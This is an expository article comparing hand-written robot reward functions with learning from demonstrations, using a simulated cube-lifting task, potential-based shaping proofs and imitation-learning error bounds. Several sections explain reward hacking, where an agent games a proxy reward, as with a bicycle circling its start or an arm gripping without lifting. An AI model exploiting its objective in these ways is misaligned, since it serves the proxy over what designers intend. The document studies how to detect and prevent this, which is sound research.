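# Writing Robot Objectives by Hand or Learning Them from Demonstrations

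## Robot objectives and the two ways of supplying them

A robot's objective is the standard for judging whether one behaviour is better than another. Robots that plan or learn need this standard in a form a computer can use, because they search through many possible movements and keep the ones that score well. A person can write the objective as a formula, called a reward function when the robot seeks a high total and a cost function when it seeks a low one. Alternatively, a person can perform the task or steer the robot through it, and an algorithm can infer from the recordings either what the robot should do or what it should aim for.

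Both methods are in everyday use, and textbooks tend to present demonstration as a way to avoid the problems of hand-written formulas. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that reward design is hard and that an optimiser can exploit a reward in unintended ways. They add that experts sometimes find it easier or safer to demonstrate a task than to specify it.

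### A cube on a table

In one standard exercise, a robot arm must lift a cube from a table and hold it at a set height. The exercise comes with robosuite, a simulator for robot-learning research that Zhu, Wong and colleagues described in *robosuite* (2020). The simulator puts the cube in a new random spot at the start of each attempt. The task is easy by current standards. In *Skill2Real* (2026), agents built on the models Sol and Opus lifted the cube in 98% and 95% of trials, respectively.

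The *state* describes the situation at one instant. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), it consists of the position of the robot's hand and fingers, the position and orientation of the cube, and the offset between hand and cube. An *action* in the paper is a list of seven numbers, three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot issues 20 actions a second, and a lower-level controller converts them into joint torques.

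A *policy* is the rule that takes the robot from states to actions. It may be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it is what training produces. After each action the robot receives a reward, written r_t for step t, and the sum of the rewards over an attempt of T steps is the *return*:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, say the robot earns 1 at every step while the cube is up, γ is 0.99, and an attempt lasts 400 steps, or 20 seconds. If the robot raises the cube at step 50 and holds it there, its return is about 59. If it takes until step 100, its return is about 35. The discount favours speed even though nobody wrote that goal into the reward.

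### Two written rewards for the same task

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Someone still has to define success. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) used a cube about 4 cm across and counted an attempt as successful once the cube's centre was more than 4 cm above the table. With h for that height in metres, the reward is:

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = 1 \text{ if } h > 0.04, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

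Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse*, because almost every state earns nothing. It is close to what the designer means but hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so to earn its first reward it must happen to bring the hand down around the cube, close the gripper and raise the arm, in that order. Until then, every attempt has a return of exactly 0, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one attempt over another. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about industrial control, where the usual convention is −1 for failure and 0 for success. A controller that never reaches the goal gets the same reward in every state.

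A *dense* reward also gives credit for partial progress. robosuite's documentation lists three terms for the cube task: up to 1 for reaching towards the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. The simulator then divides the sum by 2.25 so that the most a robot can earn in one step is 1. Let d be the distance in metres from hand to cube, and let *grasp* and *lift* each be 1 when true and 0 when false. A dense reward with those weights is:

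$$r_{\text{dense}} = \frac{(1 - \tanh(10d)) + 0.25\,\text{grasp} + 1\cdot\text{lift}}{2.25}$$

The tanh expression turns a distance into a score that climbs steeply over the last few centimetres.

| Situation | Sparse reward per step | Dense reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand 30 cm from the cube | 0 | 0.002 |
| Hand 10 cm away | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hand 5 cm away | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripping the cube, cube still on the table | 0 | 0.56 |
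| Cube held above 4 cm | 1 | 1 |

The dense column gives the algorithm feedback it can use to improve from the first attempt, but it also contains decisions that the sparse column does not and that the task does not settle. Sensible guesses at the same intention can therefore differ. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, uses the same reaching term as robosuite but makes the lifting term grow with the cube's height. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* gives reaching a weight of 1.5 and lifting a weight of 30, whereas robosuite weights them equally.

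More detailed rewards do not always work better. *AtomicRL* (2026) compared rewards for continuous progress with rewards for finishing each subtask, on long simulated manipulation tasks. With the paper's own training method, the subtask rewards gave the higher success rate. The paper's explanation is that progress rewards help while the policy rarely succeeds, but later pull it towards small local gains. The method therefore fades them out as training goes on.

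### The same task by demonstration

A person who supplies the objective by demonstration lifts the cube many times through the robot instead of writing a formula. They can do this by *teleoperation*, which means steering the arm from a distance with an input device. Zhu and colleagues support a keyboard and a 3D mouse, and the operators in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues used smartphones, some of them thousands of miles from the server that ran the simulation. Teleoperation produces a long list of pairs, each made up of a state and the action the person chose in it. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) also describes kinesthetic teaching, in which the person takes hold of the arm and moves it, and passive observation, in which the robot's sensors record a person doing the task with their own hands.

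*Behaviour cloning* treats that list as a prediction problem. It trains a policy to output actions as close as possible to the ones the person took, without using a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts imitation, which fits actions, with reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes. A cloned policy that closes the gripper 1 cm too early has made a small prediction error but may have failed the task completely.

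*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. To make the robot move, someone must then run reinforcement learning or a planner on that reward. Many different rewards can explain the same recordings, so every method of this kind needs a further rule for choosing among them.

Mandlekar and colleagues tried both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning on the cube task. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations averaging 48 steps, about eight minutes of motion in total, and the policy cloned from them lifted the cube in every test attempt. Reinforcement learning with a dense reward ran for 2.4 million steps, or about 33 hours of simulated motion. On this task and a second one, moving a can between bins, most of the policies saved during training had a success rate of 0%,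 and the last few reached roughly 70–80%. The algorithm could not solve the other three simulated tasks, even after substantial tuning.

That gap is real, but the experiment was not designed to compare the two routes. The team ran reinforcement learning, with one algorithm of its time, to collect recordings of mixed quality. Training in simulation also now takes little time and hardware. Isaac Lab-Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* trains a lifting policy from scratch in about six hours on a single graphics card by running 512 copies of the scene at once. Even cloning's perfect score depended on a written objective. The team tested saved policies throughout training and reported the best success rate, which required a rule for what counts as a lifted cube.

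### What each route asks of people

To write an objective by hand, someone chooses the reward terms, their weights and the definition of success, runs the training, watches the result and revises. In simulation, the program can read the cube's height directly. On a physical robot, someone has to build a detector. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) cites HIL-SERL, which trains a small image classifier to recognise success. The reward is also only part of the work. In the experiments in *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025), improving learning on the robosuite lifting task required running the controller at 40 commands a second instead of 20.

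Demonstration shifts the work to the operator. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, says that behaviour cloning removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risks of exploration, and that teleoperation hardware is getting cheaper. Ravichandar and colleagues point out that someone has to build the interface and that its users sometimes need lengthy training. A task as simple as cube lifting need not take many recordings; *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) used 31 on a physical arm. Operators vary a good deal in skill, though. In the study by Mandlekar and colleagues, the two best operators took 72 steps on average to lift the cube, while the two least experienced took 145.

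Inverse reinforcement learning requires people to record demonstrations and an engineer to decide what form the reward may take. Once the reward has been learned, the robot still has to learn a policy from it through reinforcement learning.

### Three sources of failure

When a trained robot arm does not lift the cube, the objective may be wrong, the training may have failed, or the objective may have been right only in the conditions where someone tested it. The robot's behaviour can look the same in all three cases. With a written reward, the designer can distinguish the first two by comparing the return of the intended behaviour with the return of the robot's actual behaviour.

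An objective is wrong if it gives unwanted behaviour a higher return than the intended behaviour. A small change can cause this. robosuite lets each attempt run for a fixed number of steps even after success, so a robot that holds the cube up keeps receiving reward. Suppose a designer instead ends the attempt as soon as the cube is up. If an arm that has gripped the cube by step 50 of 400 then lifts it, the arm receives 1 and the attempt ends. If it keeps gripping the cube without lifting, it receives 0.56 a step for the remaining 350 steps, or about 54 after discounting. The best policy under this objective never lifts the cube, and better training will only produce that policy more reliably. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a related fault, in which rewards equal to each step's gain in estimated progress can favour stopping in a safe state short of the goal over a risky attempt to finish.

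If the wanted behaviour has a higher return than the behaviour the robot learns, training has failed. A user on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, trained a lifting task with two software libraries. With the first, the arm completed the task and scored much higher than with the second, where it reached the object but never grasped it. Rewriting the reward would have been the wrong repair because, according to a reply, after a correction to the reward function the maintainers had updated the training settings only for the first library.

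An objective can also pass this check in the laboratory and fail it elsewhere. MotrixLab's lifting term applies when the cube is more than 4 cm high and the hand is within 5 cm of it. This is a fair test of lifting on a bare table, but if the cube sits on a box 5 cm tall and height is measured from the table, the arm gets the full lifting reward just by moving its hand close to the cube. Ravichandar and colleagues criticize hand-specified goals more generally because people have to specify them again when the environment changes. Demonstrations have similar limits. In the recordings by Mandlekar and colleagues, the cube always started in a small square at the centre of the table, so the perfect score applies only to that starting area, and the recordings contain no information about a cube near the edge.

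The three sources also contribute to one another. Designers usually add dense terms because training on the sparse reward has failed, and each added term can introduce a new error into the objective.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem covers every robot and task that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can do. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), for instance, relies on a proof that adding one particular form of extra reward does not change the best policy. The proof does not show that training will find that policy in a reasonable time, or that the original reward expressed what the designer wanted.

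Experiments can show what causes a robot's behaviour to change. If a team changes only the reward and keeps the robot, the algorithm and the scene the same, a difference in behaviour beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the reward. The finding is established only for that set-up until someone repeats it in another, and a result with a simulated cube may not hold in a kitchen.

Case reports mostly show that something can happen. In another Nvidia forum thread, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a user reports that a lifting task trained properly on one model of arm, but that their own robot approached the object without picking it up. Besides switching robots, the user had changed the object's starting positions and deleted one of the reward terms. Any of these three changes might have caused the failure, and the report doesn't include enough information to identify the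 cause or estimate how common the problem is.

Field observation means watching robots at work among people who are not part of a study. It is the only kind of evidence that includes situations no designer thought to test, and with enough hours of operation it can give a failure rate. But it is poor evidence of why robots fail. A self-driving car that brakes too late may have a badly weighted cost function, a policy that never learned the manoeuvre, or a camera that missed the pedestrian. The company that holds the logs generally decides how much of them outsiders see.

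## What theory says about rewards written by hand

A designer who writes a reward for lifting a cube wants an arm that lifts cubes. The reward matters only because of the policy it produces in training, so the reward that trains the arm best may describe the task poorly.

### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a formal problem. The designer has a learning algorithm A, a set of possible rewards, and a range of environments in which the learner should do well. A task metric M, which the paper calls fitness, gives a score to the record h of everything the learner does. The *reward design problem* is to find the reward with the highest expected score:

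$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[M\big(h(A, R, E)\big)\right]$$

Here h(A, R, E) is the record that results when A learns from reward R in environment E. The learner never receives M. In the paper, M scores the whole record, including the learner's early mistakes. For a robot that trains in simulation before deployment, M would score only the finished policy, for example by its success rate.

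M itself is the obvious candidate for R, and no other reward can do better if M is a sum of rewards per step and the learner always finds the best policy. Singh and colleagues studied a learner that lived for only 75,000 steps, too few to guarantee that it would find the best policy. It lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty.

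The team tried 3,240 rewards, and many produced higher scores than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one subtracted 0.05 for each step on which the learner was both hungry and thirsty, but 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. That gap of 0.04 gave the learner an immediate reason to drink. Without it, the learner would have to discover that a drink many moves earlier had made a meal possible. The gap had to be small, because learners with a strong incentive to drink ate less. With unlimited time the algorithm would have found the best policy without the thirst penalty, so the penalty compensates for limited learning time.

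In a second experiment, food was inside boxes and appeared only in the second half of the learner's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalised opening a box slightly less than doing nothing. Learners trained on it practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps while there was no food, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

Designers can't practically try thousands of rewards on a robot, because each one needs its own training run, so they try a few and revise them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of an automated version of this process. A language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button, and a separate policy trained on each reward for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

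The formula also shows two ways such a search can mislead. First, R* depends on A, so a reward that is best for one algorithm may not be best for another, as Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Second, the search is only as good as M and the environments in which the designer measures it. For example, a success rate measured on a bare table does not show what happens when the cube is on a box.

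### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

The thirst penalty is a kind of *shaping*, which means extra reward for intermediate progress. Shaping can also ruin an objective. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. The goal was 1,000 m from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In the first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. As a result, the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20–50 m, according to their account, which Klassen quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

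Circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the bicycle gets 1 point per metre of progress towards the goal, loses none for moving away, and rides in a circle of radius 30 m. Each circle brings it 60 m closer and then takes it 60 m back, so it earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 m away earns 1,000 points once. After 17 circles, or about 3.2 km, the circling bicycle has 1,020 points.

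Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that is higher where the prospects are better. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards add up as follows:

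$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels, so only the terms for the start and end states remain. If the potential of every end state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and the others keep their order. The order of the others matters for robots because training seldom reaches the optimum.

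For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and leave out discounting for the moment.

| Ride | Points for progress only | Points from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circle towards the goal | 60 | 60 |
| Half-circle away from it | 0 | −60 |
| One full circle | 60 | 0 |
| Seventeen circles | 1,020 | 0 |

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a circle no longer add up to exactly zero. If γ is 0.999 and a circle that begins and ends 1,000 m from the goal takes 100 steps, the first circle earns about 95 points. The old fault does not return, because each further circle earns less, and circling forever earns 1,000 points in total, the same as riding to the goal. The original reward therefore determines which is better, as it should.

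The same repair works on the cube. Under the faulty design that ended the attempt at the first lift, gripping the cube and waiting earned about 54, and lifting it earned 1. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for the lift and uses the dense score only as a potential, lifting becomes the better choice. Counting from the moment of the grip, lifting yields 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, while waiting until the attempt runs out yields about −0.54.

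That last figure contains a small leftover, because the potential was not zero when time ran out. The leftover is negligible at γ = 0.99 over 350 steps. Without discounting it would be the full 0.56, and the robot would in effect receive a bonus for where it was when the attempt stopped. Many robot simulators stop attempts at a fixed time, so the condition that the potential ends at zero needs checking. Knox lists two more conditions that people often overlook. The proof assumes a lookup table instead of a neural network, and without discounting it needs a task that is certain to end. The cancellation holds for any policy, including a network, but training a network is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

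Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping without this form will change the best policy in at least one environment, so a designer who wants to use such shaping safely must know something about the environment at hand. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has used direct shaping, which lacks the guarantee. Many of those rewards evidently worked, although some of the designers may not have needed shaping at all.

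How much a potential helps depends on how good it is. The ideal potential equals the return the robot could still earn from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would hardly need to train the robot. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that keep a table of estimated returns, adding the shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the table from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how to reach the goal, which the robot can correct through experience.

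### When a proxy can be gamed

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Usually the original reward is a proxy that agrees only partly with what the designer wants. Even a reward that ranks outcomes correctly can favor the wrong policy when outcomes are uncertain. Knox gives the example of a reward that gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The ranking is correct, but a policy that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, though most people would rather the car stayed parked.

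Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from every disagreement of this kind. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

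In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice scores higher on the proxy than another that leaves more rooms clean.

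The main theorem is much less reassuring. If the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy visits it. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visit frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When every policy is available, the robot can make that change by switching policies. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help, because these sets still allow small changes in all directions.

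For example, under the two-room proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0, even though it leaves more of the house clean.

The example also shows that the theorem may matter little in practice. A robot that maximises the two-room proxy cleans two rooms out of three. It has no reason to choose either policy in the comparison, and the owner is better off than without a robot. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a real robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions. They prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a robot limited to a finite set of policies, but the designer's own proxy may not be one.

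*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test. It starts from a reference policy, such as the robot's existing controller, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room with probability one half, so it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Optimising the two-room proxy then counts as an improvement. Optimising the attic-only proxy counts as hacking if the robot ignores the unrewarded rooms, because only one room gets cleaned. This test applies to the policy that training is aiming for, and an engineer can measure the reference policy before starting.

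These results hold no matter who or what produced the proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable too. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

### Objectives that leave something out

Leaving out the kitchen did little harm because cleaning the attic did not make the kitchen dirtier. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the case where improving one thing does make another worse. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the robot's objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so lowering any attribute frees resources that the robot can use to raise another. The robot keeps raising its score on the stated objective until it can raise it no further.

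Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value, because the robot keeps lowering a missing attribute as long as doing so improves its objective even slightly.

Suppose a kitchen robot divides its effort between speed, tidiness, quiet and care with glassware, and the person values the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, as in the paper's example of a system that recommends content. If each starts at 5, the person's total is 20. If the designer's objective includes only speed and tidiness, the robot raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to their minimum. If that minimum is 0, the person's total drops to about 14.

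The floor keeps that loss from being a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited loss. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for the person. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, continued optimisation drives the person's total below any given level. The first condition holds whenever extra units of an attribute are worth less and less, or require giving up more and more of the others.

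A real robot arm can usually do only limited damage, because its motors cap how hard it can press and its reach caps what it can touch. That damage can still be unacceptable if a person's hand is within reach. The model's assumption that everything competes for resources is also too strong for a narrow task. An arm lifting a cube gains nothing by breaking a glass across the room, but it may gain half a second by swinging fast past a glass next to the cube. So the designer of a limited robot only has to list the things people value that the robot can affect and could gain reward by sacrificing. That list is shorter than a list of everything people value, but the designer still has to think of each item on it, including the glass next to the cube.

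Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to build because the robot has to detect changes in things nobody named. In the second, the person keeps rewriting the objective, each time including the attributes that matter most at that moment and letting the robot make a small improvement before choosing again. This guarantee requires a robot that wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the person's revisions. Designers already revise rewards between training runs, so the second remedy suits simulation well, but on a working robot a missing term may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

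### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) makes the most alarming claim of these papers and relies on the strongest assumptions. It studies objectives that score outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them. A designer's true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The robot receives a proxy r̂, knows how its environment works, and follows the policy that is best for the proxy.

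The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†, set somewhere between the values that two robots would achieve. The first robot runs an untrained network and knows nothing about its environment or its purpose. The paper's example is a humanoid that falls over and lies there, leaving the world about as good as it was. The second robot is superintelligent but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it will skilfully rearrange the world towards something nobody chose.

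Their first theorem gives the least information about r\* that the proxy must contain if the expected result is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,v\big)$$

Here v is the mean value of the world after a capable robot has maximised an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable robot could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. When p is tiny, describing one safe outcome achieves little, because that outcome will probably turn out to be impossible. The proxy then has to cover roughly 1/p alternatives.

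With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the easiest outcome is attainable once in a billion times, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits of information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For an AI that maintains software, they suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

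The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad tells the robot nothing about any other. People's preferences are much more regular. For example, a broken glass on the left of the table is about as bad as one on the right. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known classes of equal value and p refers to the easiest class to reach. It argues that p could still be tiny in complex settings.

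Suppose that in cube lifting the only things that matter are whether the cube is up and whether everything else on the table is intact. A capable arm can reach those outcomes in nearly every attempt, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 4 bits. A bound this low no longer supports the argument that a safe reward is too long to write, though it does not make any particular reward safe. The argument becomes stronger again as a robot's task and reach widen, because fewer outcomes are then reliably attainable and more of them matter.

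The assumption that an untrained agent is harmless may hold for software, but it fits physical robots poorly. An untrained humanoid can fall on someone, and a heavy arm is dangerous even when it moves at random. Incompetence is a separate hazard from a bad objective, and the paper's model covers only the bad objective.

Its third theorem is more encouraging for robots of limited ability. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies do not always turn out equally good. The limit works by keeping the robot close to those uninformed policies. Engineers do something similar when they stop training early or penalise a policy for straying from a trusted one, but the theorem does not specify how far to optimise.

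Marklund and colleagues apply their result to rewards written by hand and to learned rewards, including those fitted to people's choices between outcomes. The result does not cover behaviour cloning, because behaviour cloning does not score outcomes.

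## What theory says about learning goals from demonstrations

A cloned policy has no reward to exploit, but it learns from the states the demonstrator reached and then has to act in the states its own actions lead to, which may differ. Inverse reinforcement learning can't identify the reward the demonstrator had in mind from recordings alone, because any set of recordings also fits many other rewards.

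### How small copying errors grow

Suppose every recording shows the gripper coming down directly over the cube, but the cloned policy brings it down 1 cm to the left. No recording covers that position, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may move the gripper further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

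The argument is short. Let a task last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs. The chance that the policy departs from the expert at some point in a run is then at most Tε. After that it may be in states nobody recorded, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. With J for the expected total cost, π̂ for the cloned policy and π\* for the expert, this gives:

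$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the extra cost is about 2.3 for a cube lift of 48 steps, the average length in the recordings by Mandlekar and colleagues. For a task of 400 steps, the bound is 160. If errors had no effect on later states, the policy would make an average of 0.4 mistakes over those 400 steps.

Some tasks are this bad. A policy might have a 40% chance of knocking the cube off the table with its first action and otherwise copy the expert perfectly. Its average error rate over 400 steps is 0.1%, but if it loses one point for every step without the cube, it loses 160 points on average. Most mistakes do less harm, because the arm can usually move back.

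### Asking the expert about the robot's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made use of that possibility of recovery. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now measure ε in the states that the *learned policy* visits. The bound becomes:

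$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The proof considers runs in which the policy controls the robot for some number of steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total loss. Adding up these changes over all T steps, with an error rate of ε, gives a bound of uTε. If the expert can undo any mistake with an added loss of 5, the bound for 400 steps and a 0.1% error rate is 2 instead of 160. If a mistake can push the cube out of reach for good, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

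This result is useful only if training produces a low error rate in the robot's own states. Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), which works towards this in rounds. It first clones a policy from ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs that policy, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state the robot reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. By the second round, the data include what to do when the gripper is 1 cm too far left, because the robot has already reached that state.

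Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the states collected over all the rounds. The guarantee is therefore weak for a network too simple to learn both the task and the recoveries. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a well-behaved training loss.

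The main burden falls on the expert, who has to name the right action at every state the robot reaches while someone else steers it. Early policies also make many mistakes, some in states that no competent policy would visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert take some of the actions in the first rounds and reduce that share over time.

### Is the square unavoidable?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² bound is too pessimistic in an important case. The usual argument for the bound combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. In the first, each bad run contains just one wrong action, so a given error rate spoils as many runs as possible. In the second, bad runs are wrong at nearly every step, which is the only way the error rate can be as high as the number of recordings permits.

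Counting whole runs avoids the problem. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of them the expert's, and training keeps only those that match all 200 recordings exactly. A candidate that departs from the expert in 8% of runs has about a 1-in-18-million chance of matching all 200 by luck. The chance that any such candidate remains is therefore about 6%, whether a run lasts 48 steps or 400.

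Foster and colleagues proved a general version for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which trains a policy to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability. With n recordings, a set Π of candidate policies and total rewards that range from 0 to R, the loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If the only reward is 1 for success, R is 1 and the loss does not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to length. Earlier work had achieved this proportional growth only by questioning the expert during training. Foster and colleagues also proved that such questioning cannot improve on their result without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

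The result requires the expert to always do the same thing in the same state and the robot to use one policy throughout the task. A robot that learns a separate policy for every moment has T times as much to learn, which makes the dependence on T quadratic again. The dependence can also be quadratic when the expert's choices vary, as people's do, unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues still expect corrections from an expert to help in practice, for reasons the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture.

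### Why motor commands are harder to copy

These bounds count an action as correct only if it exactly matches the expert's, an assumption that suits chess moves better than motor commands. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, and a trained network will practically never reproduce all of them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples are enough to learn a smooth function to within an error of about 1/n, but the expected share of wrong answers stays at 100%. That makes ε equal to 1, so the bounds for cloning and DAgger are both useless.

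Measuring the size of the errors instead leads to a worse result. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the expert is smooth and predictable, and in which any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert at the controls. Even there, a smooth policy learned from recordings alone can have an execution error at least proportional to

$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here ε_n is the size of the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states. The factor 1.05^T is about 10 for 48 steps and about 300 million for 400 steps, so on long tasks only the ceiling limits the damage.

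This happens because a correction that works on one machine can destabilise another. Suppose a robot's sideways error halves at every step if nobody intervenes. On machine A, a certain correction multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the error still shrinks. Machine B's motor turns the other way, so the same correction multiplies the error by 1.5, and a 1 mm error grows to 58 mm after 10 steps and more than 3 m after 20. If the expert never drifts sideways, the robot cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has. In this simple example it could avoid the risk by never correcting, but the paper's construction removes that option, because a policy that did nothing would fail to match the expert on the recordings.

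The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials. But it concerns the hardest tasks in a family, and errors may matter much less on an ordinary robot. When Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning to train a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, its performance did not get worse as tasks got longer.

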